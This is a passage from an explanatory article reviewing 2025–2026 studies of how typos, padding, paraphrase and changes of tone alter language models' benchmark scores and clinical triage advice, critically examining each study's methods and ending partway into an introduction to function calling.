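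These safeguards work when the failure is visible in the output's format. If a change in the prompt's wording leads the model to write "delivery" when the correct answer is "billing", the reply is still on the list of allowed answers and passes every format check. A loose rule for extracting answers can also produce a valid but wrong value. For example, a program that takes the first number from "Of the 3 invoices, 2 are unpaid" will record three unpaid invoices. Catching these errors requires independent information about the right answer, which a deployed program often doesn't have.

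## Typos, padding and paraphrase: the Brittlebench study

Most of the large swings described so far come from models released between 2019 and 2024. *Brittlebench*, which Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta published in March 2026 and later revised, tests whether larger and newer models have the same problem. It covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The questions come from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Many of the study's changes damage or rewrite the words of each question, which FormatSpread left alone.

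### Four kinds of change

The 15 changes fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos; deleted stopwords (short words such as "of" and "the"); split words; merged words; spaces around punctuation; runs of extra spaces |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
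| Paraphrase | Different words; different sentence structure; a free rewrite |

Some of these changes are severe. The typo program picks each word with 50% probability, then alters each character in it with 50% probability. About half the words therefore contain errors, and an eight-letter word that the program picks has about four. Another program inserts up to ten spaces after one character in ten.

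Few templates contain damage like this, so the word-level results are little help to a developer choosing a layout. They are more relevant to messages from careless users, although few people type this badly.

### Whether a damaged question keeps its meaning

Romanou and colleagues also require a meaning-preserving change to keep the information needed to answer the question. They kept typos out of equations and other mathematical expressions. For the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted stopwords, split words and merged words), three experts compared a sample of altered questions with the originals. GPT-5 then made the same comparison for 2,400 questions, and its judgments matched the experts' 94% of the time.

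GPT-5 found only five questions that no longer had a reliable answer. In these, the change had affected critical wording, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". About 98% of the human ratings of the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, were 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

This check probably understates the damage. The reviewers saw each altered question next to the original, so they knew what every garbled word had been, whereas the tested model receives only the altered version. Asking people to answer the altered questions without the originals would show how much accuracy a careful human loses.

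The definition also works poorly for computer code. On HumanEval, a test of Python programming, word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied stray spaces from the prompt into their programs and wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which Python can't run. Spaces are part of Python's grammar, so splitting a variable's name is not a neutral change, although a human programmer would have repaired it.

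### Splitting the variance into item difficulty and wording

A model's answers vary in correctness because some questions are harder than others and because some wordings suit it better. *Brittlebench* separates these two causes. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance of these numbers then has two parts:

total variance = variance of the items' averages + average variance within items

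Take three items, each in four wordings:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance within item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Six of the 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. The items' averages are 1, 0.5 and 0. Their variance is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.167, which is the part due to item difficulty.
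3. The average variance within items is (0 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.083, which is the part due to wording.
4. The brittleness score is the share due to wording: 0.083 / 0.25, or one third.

To get a model's overall brittleness score, the researchers add up the variance due to wording on all six tests and divide by the sum of the total variances. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than 25% in the two commercial ones. If a model's accuracy on a test is 77%, a brittleness score of 25% means that switching from one wording to another changes whether the model is right on roughly 9% of the questions.

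Hua and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that sensitivity is mostly an artifact of scoring, but their data imply brittleness scores close to those of the commercial models in *Brittlebench*. The brittleness score is almost equal to 1 − κ, where κ is the chance-corrected agreement between templates. Their κ of 0.77 on ARC-Challenge corresponds to a score of about 21%, and their κ of 0.67 on GPQA Diamond to about 30%. These scores are well below those of the open models, possibly because Hua and colleagues used milder changes and human grading.

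Because the score is a ratio, it also depends on a model's accuracy. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 questions, and each answers ten of them correctly in only half of the wordings. One always gets the other 90 right, and its brittleness score is 53%. The other always gets 45 right and 45 wrong, and its score is 10%. They have the same number of unstable questions, so comparing brittleness scores alone would be misleading.

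Guessing also raises the score, to nearly 100% for a model that guesses at random, because no question is consistently easy or hard for such a model. Wording accounts for over half of the variance across models on both GPQA and MMLU. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models are now about equally competent on these two tests and differ mainly in robustness. But GPQA is hard, and guessing by the weaker models seems at least as likely an explanation there.

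The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the share of variance attributed to wording includes run-to-run variation and is an upper bound. They point out that a harsher set of changes would raise every score. The "half of the variance" result therefore depends on these 15 changes and is not a general property of the models.

### Accuracy losses by type of change

The table gives the accuracy lost to the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points averaged over the six tests, without few-shot examples. "None" means that every paraphrase raised accuracy.

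| Model | Accuracy before | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
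| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | None |

The commercial models are no better than the open ones at handling damaged words, but they are much steadier when the prompt has padding. Runs of extra spaces did the most harm to Opus 4.5, and typos did the most harm to GPT-5. The average word-level change did less harm, lowering scores by 3.2 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, a small loss for text in which half the words contain errors.

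Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, padding the prompt with spaces raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 1.5 points for no obvious reason.

GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under nearly every change other than padding, including all three kinds of paraphrase and the addition of spaces around punctuation. The 95% confidence interval for its paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling the six tests, so its width means that the loss differed greatly between them. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause, perhaps in how GPT-5's answers were read on one or two tests. The paraphrase loss of 5.66 points is therefore weak evidence that paraphrases confuse GPT-5. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting people don't usually use for hard questions.

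### How the open models' answers were scored

Qwen3-32B scores higher in the table than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, probably because the models were tested under different conditions. The commercial models had to reply with only a letter. An appendix to *Brittlebench* describes a different prompt, which lets a model reason before putting its letter inside an answer tag for a program to extract. The open models' scores appear to come from this prompt.

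The paper also reports results for the open models under likelihood scoring. Qwen3-32B starts at 54.8% under this method, compared with 81.5% in the other set of results. Padding lowers Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 2.4 points under likelihood scoring and 9.5 points in the other set. Letting a model write its answer doesn't make its score steadier if a rigid rule is then used to extract the letter.

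Unreadable answers probably explain the worst results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy fell from 33.1% to 10.7% with few-shot examples and quotation marks around the prompt. Guessing would give roughly 20% to 25% on these tests, so the program must have failed to find a valid letter in many replies.

The mathematics results raise a similar doubt. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.8% to 65.6%. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for Llama 3.3 70B on 100 unaltered questions from the same test. The *Brittlebench* set-up evidently captures much less than the model can do, so some of these changes may have affected the form of the answer more than the arithmetic.

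### Changes in the ranking of models

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores, so the rank correlations are more informative. Swapping two neighbors in a list of six gives a correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, only slightly lower.

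Quotation marks and line breaks at the ends of the prompt had a larger effect. Without few-shot examples, their correlations were 0.67 and 0.63, about what would result from moving the best of the six models to fourth place. With few-shot examples, both correlations rose to 0.74. Someone who compares open models on one layout has good reason to worry about this kind of padding, but much less reason to worry about stray spaces.

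### Two changes at once

Real prompts often contain several irregularities at once. To see how these combine, Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in sequence to the MMLU questions they gave Qwen3-8B. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either change alone, and some lowered it by up to about 45%. A model that started at 75% and lost 45 points would score 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

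Losses this large suggest that the changes interact. Across all six tests without few-shot examples, the most harmful padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 16.5 points, and the most harmful word-level change lowered it by 8.5. If the figures for MMLU are similar, they add up to about 25 points, far less than 45. A developer who tested each change separately and added up the losses would then have underestimated the risk. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one test, and the researchers do not report comparable results for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

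The outcome also depended on which change came first, partly because the two orders produce different texts. If a program splits words and then adds typos, the typos fall on the fragments, whereas if it adds the typos first, it splits words that are already misspelled. The 15 changes form 105 pairs, so testing every pair in both orders requires 210 sequences.

Repeating one kind of change had less predictable results. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose. Extra spaces and line breaks mostly left accuracy stable or made it fluctuate, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharp drops.

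### Whether larger models are steadier

Larger models lose slightly less when words are damaged. In the table above, the largest word-level loss falls from 9.3 points for Qwen3-4B to 8.5 for Qwen3-8B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B. Padding losses don't follow this trend, since Qwen3-8B loses more than twice as much as Qwen3-4B.

Other studies from 2026 report similar results. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness among small open models. Zhu and colleagues swapped neighboring letters in one word out of ten and found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 13 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B had lost 28.

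High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user's message asks for. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean messages, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they did for Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size. The exact ratio is uncertain because the study used only 500 messages and one random set of typos. Putting the messages in lower case did not measurably reduce accuracy, and removing punctuation barely reduced it.

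### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

A model that reasons before answering has a chance to work out what a garbled word was. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted stopwords and runs of extra spaces:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original questions | Damaged questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

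Reasoning reduced the loss by only 0.41 points, or about 15% (the paper gives 17%). With reasoning, the damage still raised the error rate by about a third, from 7.0% to 9.4%, which is practically the same proportion as without it (8.0% to 10.8%).

These losses are smaller than those in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. The two analyses weight the tests differently, and the researchers also left out of this comparison every question on which a program could not extract an answer. If damaged prompts produce more unreadable answers, leaving these out would make the loss look smaller.

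GPT-5 also rated the quality of Opus 4.5's reasoning out of 100, and its ratings were two to three points lower on damaged questions. Reasoning with higher ratings more often led to a correct answer. The researchers infer that reasoning helps mainly when the damage has not spoiled it. But GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, and a judge that knows the answer may give lower ratings to reasoning that leads to a wrong one, even when told not to.

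On the newer GPT-5.4, reasoning made the loss larger. Zhu and colleagues altered one character in one out of every ten words, either by replacing it with a neighboring key or by swapping two letters. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four tests:

| GPT-5.4 | Original questions | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| With high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

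With 400 questions, each loss has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so the difference between the rows might shrink in a larger test. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reasoning removes the problem.

More surprisingly, such light damage lowered GPT-5.4's score more than the heavy typos lowered Opus 4.5's. This may be because one of the four tests was GSM8K, where typos could change the numbers in the questions. Swapping the digits in "48", for example, gives "84", which makes a different problem with a different answer. On GSM8K, the open models' correct answers became wrong 77% of the time when the damage hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Zhu and colleagues note that a damaged number is still a valid number and that nobody could recover the original from the text. Some of the "errors" may therefore be right answers to altered questions. *Brittlebench* avoided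 much of this problem by protecting mathematical expressions.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the rest of the loss to the way typos change a word's tokens. A misspelling such as "expkains" splits a familiar word into unusual fragments, and the model's attention shifts toward them. Fillers such as "um" or "you know" add tokens but leave the existing words intact, and they hardly affected accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on the original GSM8K questions, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

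A more direct comparison gives weaker evidence that the fragments do harm. On 500 problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with added neutral words, 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. All three kinds of prompt had the same average length, so if the fragments did harm, both kinds of typo should have lowered the score more than the neutral words did, but swapped letters lowered it less.

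GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest model with published results on typos or paraphrases. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested a later model, GPT-5.5, with random padding.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Most models in *Brittlebench* handled paraphrases well, but *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) found large losses from replacing words with synonyms. The study tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.3 70B wrote two versions of each question. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive.

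| Average loss | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a passage (word overlap) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, clinical guidelines (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar. Their sample question suggests another explanation for the MMLU result, which is that replacing words with synonyms can make a question harder. The question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. In the synonym version, this becomes "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". Llama was told to keep technical terms but replaced these anyway. A student who knew the theory might still guess the right option, but would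 no longer see its usual name.

Open models with at least 8 billion parameters all lost between 7.6 and 9.7 points, and the ranking of the 23 models on MMLU stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.98). Such similar losses fit the explanation that the rewriting spoiled some of the questions for every model. If the models were merely sensitive to wording, one would expect different words to affect different models.

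The losses from changed sentence structure are probably a better guide to prompt sensitivity, because the technical terms stay the same. They are close to those in *Brittlebench*, where changing sentence structure lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points without few-shot examples. The smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano lost 1.8 and 2.2 points on MMLU, which is another reason to doubt that paraphrasing alone lowered GPT-5's score by over 5 points.

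Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy lost. The smallest models account for much of this correlation. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters scored 13.3% on the original questions and Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7%, so neither had much accuracy to lose. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

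### Rewriting in different styles

The studies above count right and wrong answers, which is impossible for requests such as "write a story". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used a judge model instead. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. Two rewrites were paraphrases, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style (for instance, to a legal contract's), two made the request vaguer and two added typos and messy spacing. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in total, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

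For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 grades. Across instructions, the two were related as follows:

mean grade = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The fitted line predicts a mean grade of 88 for an instruction whose grades have a standard deviation of 5, and a mean of 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. It accounts for 70% of the variance in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and take it as a sign that quality and robustness have common causes.

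Much of the relationship may follow from the grading scale. If ten answers get 90 and an eleventh fails with 20, that failure lowers the mean from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20. Means close to 100 also leave little room for variation. A model that occasionally failed at random would produce a similar line.

The size of the standard deviations is also hard to interpret. Grok-4-fast graded every answer against the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a vaguer rewrite could lose points. It was also instructed to use the full range of grades and to give different grades even for subtle differences, which creates variation in grades between answers of nearly equal quality. Qwen-plus answered each prompt once, so the standard deviations also include run-to-run variation.

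## Patients' wording and clinical triage advice

People increasingly describe their symptoms to chatbots, and they can word the same complaint in many ways. If the wording changes the advice, a patient may visit a clinic unnecessarily or stay at home with a condition that needs treatment. Researchers can also ask physicians to judge the reworded messages, to check whether a change that affects a model also affects an expert.

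### Three decisions about each patient

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with ten physicians on triage, the decision about how much care a patient needs. For each patient, they asked three yes-or-no questions:

- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- Does the patient need a medical resource, such as a laboratory test, a scan or a referral to a specialist?

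The 1,954 cases came from posts on a medical forum on Reddit, messages from cancer patients with a summary of their records, short structured vignettes, and exam and dermatology questions. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways. Two rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, after a program excluded cases with terms such as "pregnancy" or "prostate". The other two changed the tone of only the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages.

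The changes in tone were mild. The "colorful" version added intensifiers, changing "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" to "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". The "uncertain" version added hedges, changing the same patient's "Should I be worried?!" to "I'm not sure if I should be worried?"

Three physicians read each version of 671 of the cases, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority verdict on the original version counted as the correct answer for all versions. The five models, all released between May 2024 and mid-2025, were GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

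Two examples show how small changes in wording altered the models' advice. A patient with stomach pain wrote of having had "something somewhat spicy for lunch", which the uncertain version changed to "something possibly spicy". None of the five models recommended a test or other resource for the original, but all of them did for the rewrite. A cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked, "Is this a side effect of my treatment". The rewrite added "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect", and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and a test. The physicians' verdict was the same for both versions of each message, and they judged that the cancer patient needed both a visit and a test.

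### How much accuracy fell when the tone changed

Physicians' accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 94.0% on the original cases, depending on the decision, and from 78.5% to 90.7% when the tone changed. An appendix gives average losses of 18.5 points for Qwen, 15.4 for DeepSeek, 10.9 for GPT-4o, 8.2 for Llama and 2.4 for MedGemma.

As Gourabathina and colleagues point out, these figures do not isolate the effect of tone. The baseline covers all four sources, but the tone rewrites cover only two, and the forum posts were the hardest source for the physicians even in their original wording. The second column below compares each rewrite with the original results from the same two sources. The third, which is stricter, uses only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions, and compares each model's accuracy on them before and after the rewrite. Both columns are calculated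 from the paper's detailed results.

| Average loss under changed tone, in points | Against all original cases | Same two sources | Cases with a stable physician verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5.7 | 3.7 | −1.3 (a gain) |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.5 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 15.4 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 (a gain) |

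On the strictest measure, GPT-4o's loss is half the headline figure, while Qwen and DeepSeek still lose about 15 points. A 15-point loss means at least 15% of the decisions changed, and probably more, because gains offset some of the losses.

Stability alone doesn't make MedGemma's advice useful, since a model that gave every patient the same advice would be perfectly stable. MedGemma was only 70% to 78% accurate on the original cases, while always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 86%.

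The physicians' figures also need careful interpretation. On the original cases, each physician's vote helped decide the correct answer, so even a two-to-one split gave the three an average accuracy of 67%. Other physicians read the rewrites, and their votes did not affect the answer key, so their accuracy would probably have been lower even if the text had not changed. The third column has the opposite bias because it includes only cases in which the physicians' majority did not change. It shows that models change their advice when physicians don't, but it doesn't measure how sensitive physicians are to rewording.

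### Gender rewrites as a comparison

If tone caused these losses, changing the tone should do more harm than changing the patient's gender. The forum posts allow a direct comparison because all four rewrites cover them. They also have nearly complete data, whereas about a quarter of the expected model answers to the exam and dermatology cases are missing. The losses below are averages over the three decisions:

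| Loss on forum posts, in points | Original accuracy | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colorful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1% | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1% | 7.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8% | 13.2 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2% | 15.3 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5% | −0.8 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

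Only GPT-4o's score clearly fell more when the tone changed than with the other rewrites. For Llama and Qwen, all four rewrites lowered the score by about the same amount, while DeepSeek's score fell more when the gender changed. With about 165 posts, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

As with GPT-5 in *Brittlebench*, the similar losses may have a common cause. Any small change to a post may change these models' answers in borderline cases, or GPT-4o may have altered more than it was instructed to. DeepSeek's results look especially odd. Swapping the gender in the posts lowered its accuracy on the visit decision from 81.0% to 51.8% but slightly raised its accuracy on self-management. A flaw in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers could produce this pattern. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the posts while keeping both gender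 and tone unchanged.

The comparison with physicians is better supported than the claim about tone. GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lost more than the physicians did under every rewrite, even though the answer key probably exaggerated the physicians' losses.

### Unnecessary care and missed care

Average accuracy doesn't show the direction of errors, so Gourabathina and colleagues count two kinds separately. "Overburden" is unnecessary care, such as a visit physicians considered superfluous. "Harm" includes failing to recommend care that a patient needs. On the original cases, most of the models had higher overburden rates than the physicians, and rewriting the cases often raised the models' rates further. A clinic that used such a model to reduce its workload could end up with more visits and tests.

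The errors did not all go in this direction. Under some rewrites, Qwen rarely advised against self-care unnecessarily but made harmful errors substantially more often on the self-management question, and DeepSeek had high rates of both kinds of error on the questions about visits and resources. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by making every recommendation a little more or less cautious.

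### Whether tone is evidence

A change in a patient's tone may also change the clinical information in the message. A patient who writes "really very painful" may be in more pain than one who writes "painful", and a patient who is unsure about a symptom gives weaker evidence of it. In the stomach-pain example, "possibly spicy" makes the harmless explanation less certain, so ordering a test is slightly more reasonable. If physicians respond to such cues, a model that does the same isn't malfunctioning.

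The physicians' verdicts offer a way to test this objection. The table shows how often their majority changed between the original and the rewrite, calculated from the number of cases that the researchers kept for the stricter comparison:

| Share of cases with a changed physician majority | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colorful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-management | 23% | 23% | 26% | 23% |
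| Visit | 10% | 10% | 12% | 9% |
| Resource | 11% | 11% | 14% | 13% |

These results give little sign that physicians treated a few added intensifiers or hedges as medical evidence. Their verdict on self-management changed in about a quarter of the cases when the patient's tone was different, but it changed almost as often when only the patient's gender was different. Different physicians read each version, so much of this variation probably comes from ordinary disagreement among them. The slightly higher figures for tone may be because those cases came from the two sources on which physicians agreed least when reading the original wording.

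A physician can become more worried without changing a yes-or-no answer, and Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer does not prove that two versions of a message are clinically equivalent. A message written in real panic may also contain more information than a calm post to which GPT-4o has added "really". The objection is therefore stronger for large, natural differences in tone than for the light edits in this study.

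An extra space or line break gives a physician no information about an illness, so a model that changes its advice because of one is making an error. The same is true of most isolated typos, although suddenly garbled writing can be a symptom of a stroke. *Sense and Sensitivity* tested neither whitespace nor typos, so its results can't show how often such changes alter triage advice. The program removed cases about reproductive health, but some other diseases are more common in one sex, so swapping the patient's gender may occasionally change how likely a diagnosis is.

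### Medical students and model-written summaries

A smaller study from the same group, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), had used stronger changes of style. It used the same three questions on 800 texts. Llama-3-8B rewrote patients' messages to add exclamations such as "wow" or hedges such as "kind of". Thirty-six medical students served as human raters, with three rating each text. The models tested were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all of which date from 2024 or earlier or belong to model families from that time.

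The paper concludes that gender and style affect models more than people. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well a rater's decision on the original predicts the decision on the rewrite:

MI = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here, a is the decision on the original, b is the decision on the rewrite, and the sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is supposed to mean more stable decisions.

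However, the measure also depends on how often a rater's answer is yes. A model that recommended self-management for 5% of patients and never changed a recommendation would have a mutual information of only 0.20. A student who recommended it for half of the patients and changed one decision in ten, equally often in each direction, would score higher, at 0.37, despite being less stable.

The models almost never recommended self-management and almost always recommended a resource. The students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often on average, so their higher mutual information may come from more varied decisions. The share of decisions that changed would be a better measure. The paper uses it in its second experiment but doesn't report it for this comparison in the main text.

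The second experiment changed the format of 100 exam and dermatology cases. Two copies of GPT-4 simulated a conversation between a doctor and a patient, with the patient's answers based on the original case. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's replies. This time, the students were more sensitive. They recommended self-management over 30% more often and resources 20% less often with the summaries than with the original cases, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed.

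The students may have been right to change their decisions. If the simulated doctor never asked about a symptom, the simulated patient never mentioned it, and the summary left it out. Such a summary describes a milder case, so it doesn't preserve the original meaning. Gourabathina and colleagues consider missing information a possible explanation, and also suggest that models may interpret model-written text better than people do. A simpler possible explanation is that models that recommend a test for almost everyone have little room to change their recommendations.

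### Medical synonyms and spelling errors

The evidence on medical terms and typos is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia". Another rearranged sentences and replaced terms with related ones.

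Alkaeed warns in the abstract of changed diagnoses and dangerous doses, but the measured effects are small. GPT-3.5 gave a valid response to 99.2% of the original prompts, 96.1% of those with synonyms and 94.2% of the rearranged ones. In the conclusion, Alkaeed describes declines of this size as losses of accuracy, but the table reports the share of valid responses and each response's similarity to a reference answer, not the share of correct diagnoses. Alkaeed acknowledges that two texts can be very similar even if one contains an extra "not".

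As with the synonyms that Kostić and colleagues used, some of the replacements may distort the question's meaning. In one example, "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, became "stethoscope", the instrument used.

On spelling errors, Alkaeed cites a 2024 test by Bolton and colleagues in which GPT-4 kept its score of 0.84 on biomedical questions even with three characters altered. The text was altered much less than in *Brittlebench*, and answering a biomedical question is a different task from advising a patient.

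### People and models with the same altered instructions

Outside medicine, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) changed the instructions given to both people and models in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* Both groups rated how offensive a text was and identified the emotion in a description of an event. The study used five open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: two versions of Llama 3, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B and Falcon3-7B.

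Each model answered 100 times for every text and version of the instructions, and ten people answered each version. The researchers then compared the distribution of answers with the distribution under the original instructions. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. These are some of the results:

| Task and change to the instructions | Five models | People | Significant for people? |
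|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: "or" added before the last label | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Offensiveness: typo in the labels | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Offensiveness: different number of labels | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Emotion: labels in shuffled order | 0.12–0.25 | 0.29 | No |
| Emotion: typo in the labels | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
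| Emotion: synonyms as labels | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Emotion: request to be careful | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

The people's divergences are high mostly because each compares two small groups. Any two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers, so even the added "or" produces a divergence of 0.31, and the other changes should be measured against that level. For people, most barely exceed it. The standard deviation across all the changes is 0.03 for people, compared with 0.14 for the models.

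People were clearly sensitive to the choice of labels. When synonyms replaced the emotion labels, their divergence rose to 0.44, within the range of the models. This is understandable, because the boundaries between emotions can shift with the words used to name them. People and models were therefore most similar in their response to a change that may alter the task itself.

According to the abstract, typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. The results support this overall, but reversing the labels significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and one typo in the labels significantly changed their choice of emotion. Li and colleagues ran 18 such tests, so about one p-value below 0.05 would be expected by chance. Their test also treats one person's answers to different texts as independent, but an unusually strict rater can shift many answers at once, which makes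 the results look more certain than they are.

The request to be careful had the opposite pattern, significantly affecting people's choice of emotion but hardly changing the models' answers. If that result holds up, a model's answers can stay stable under a new instruction because the model fails to respond to something that would affect a person's answers.

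## Tool descriptions and system prompts in deployed software

In deployed software, the user usually writes only a small part of the prompt. Developers write the rest, including the system prompt and the descriptions of any tools the model may use, and they revise it often. Some revisions change only the wording, while others change the content by adding an instruction, leaving out information or making a description false. A model should respond to changes in content, so the resulting errors are not evidence of prompt sensitivity, even when the edit was a single sentence.

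### How a program lets a model call its functions

A language model produces only text, so it can't look up a record or open a file by itself. Developers address this with function calling, also called tool use. The program gives the model a list of functions, the model writes which one to call, and the program runs it.

A simple example comes from Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, a test of how well models choose and fill in such calls. The user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the program offers three tools. The tool names below are from the test, and the descriptions are invented for illustration:

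```
country_info.capital
  Returns the capital city of a country.
  country: the name of the country

country_info.largest_city
  Returns the city with the most inhabitants.
  country: the name of the country

country_info.population
  Returns the number of inhabitants.
  country: the name of the country
```

1. The program sends the model the system prompt, the user's question and this list.
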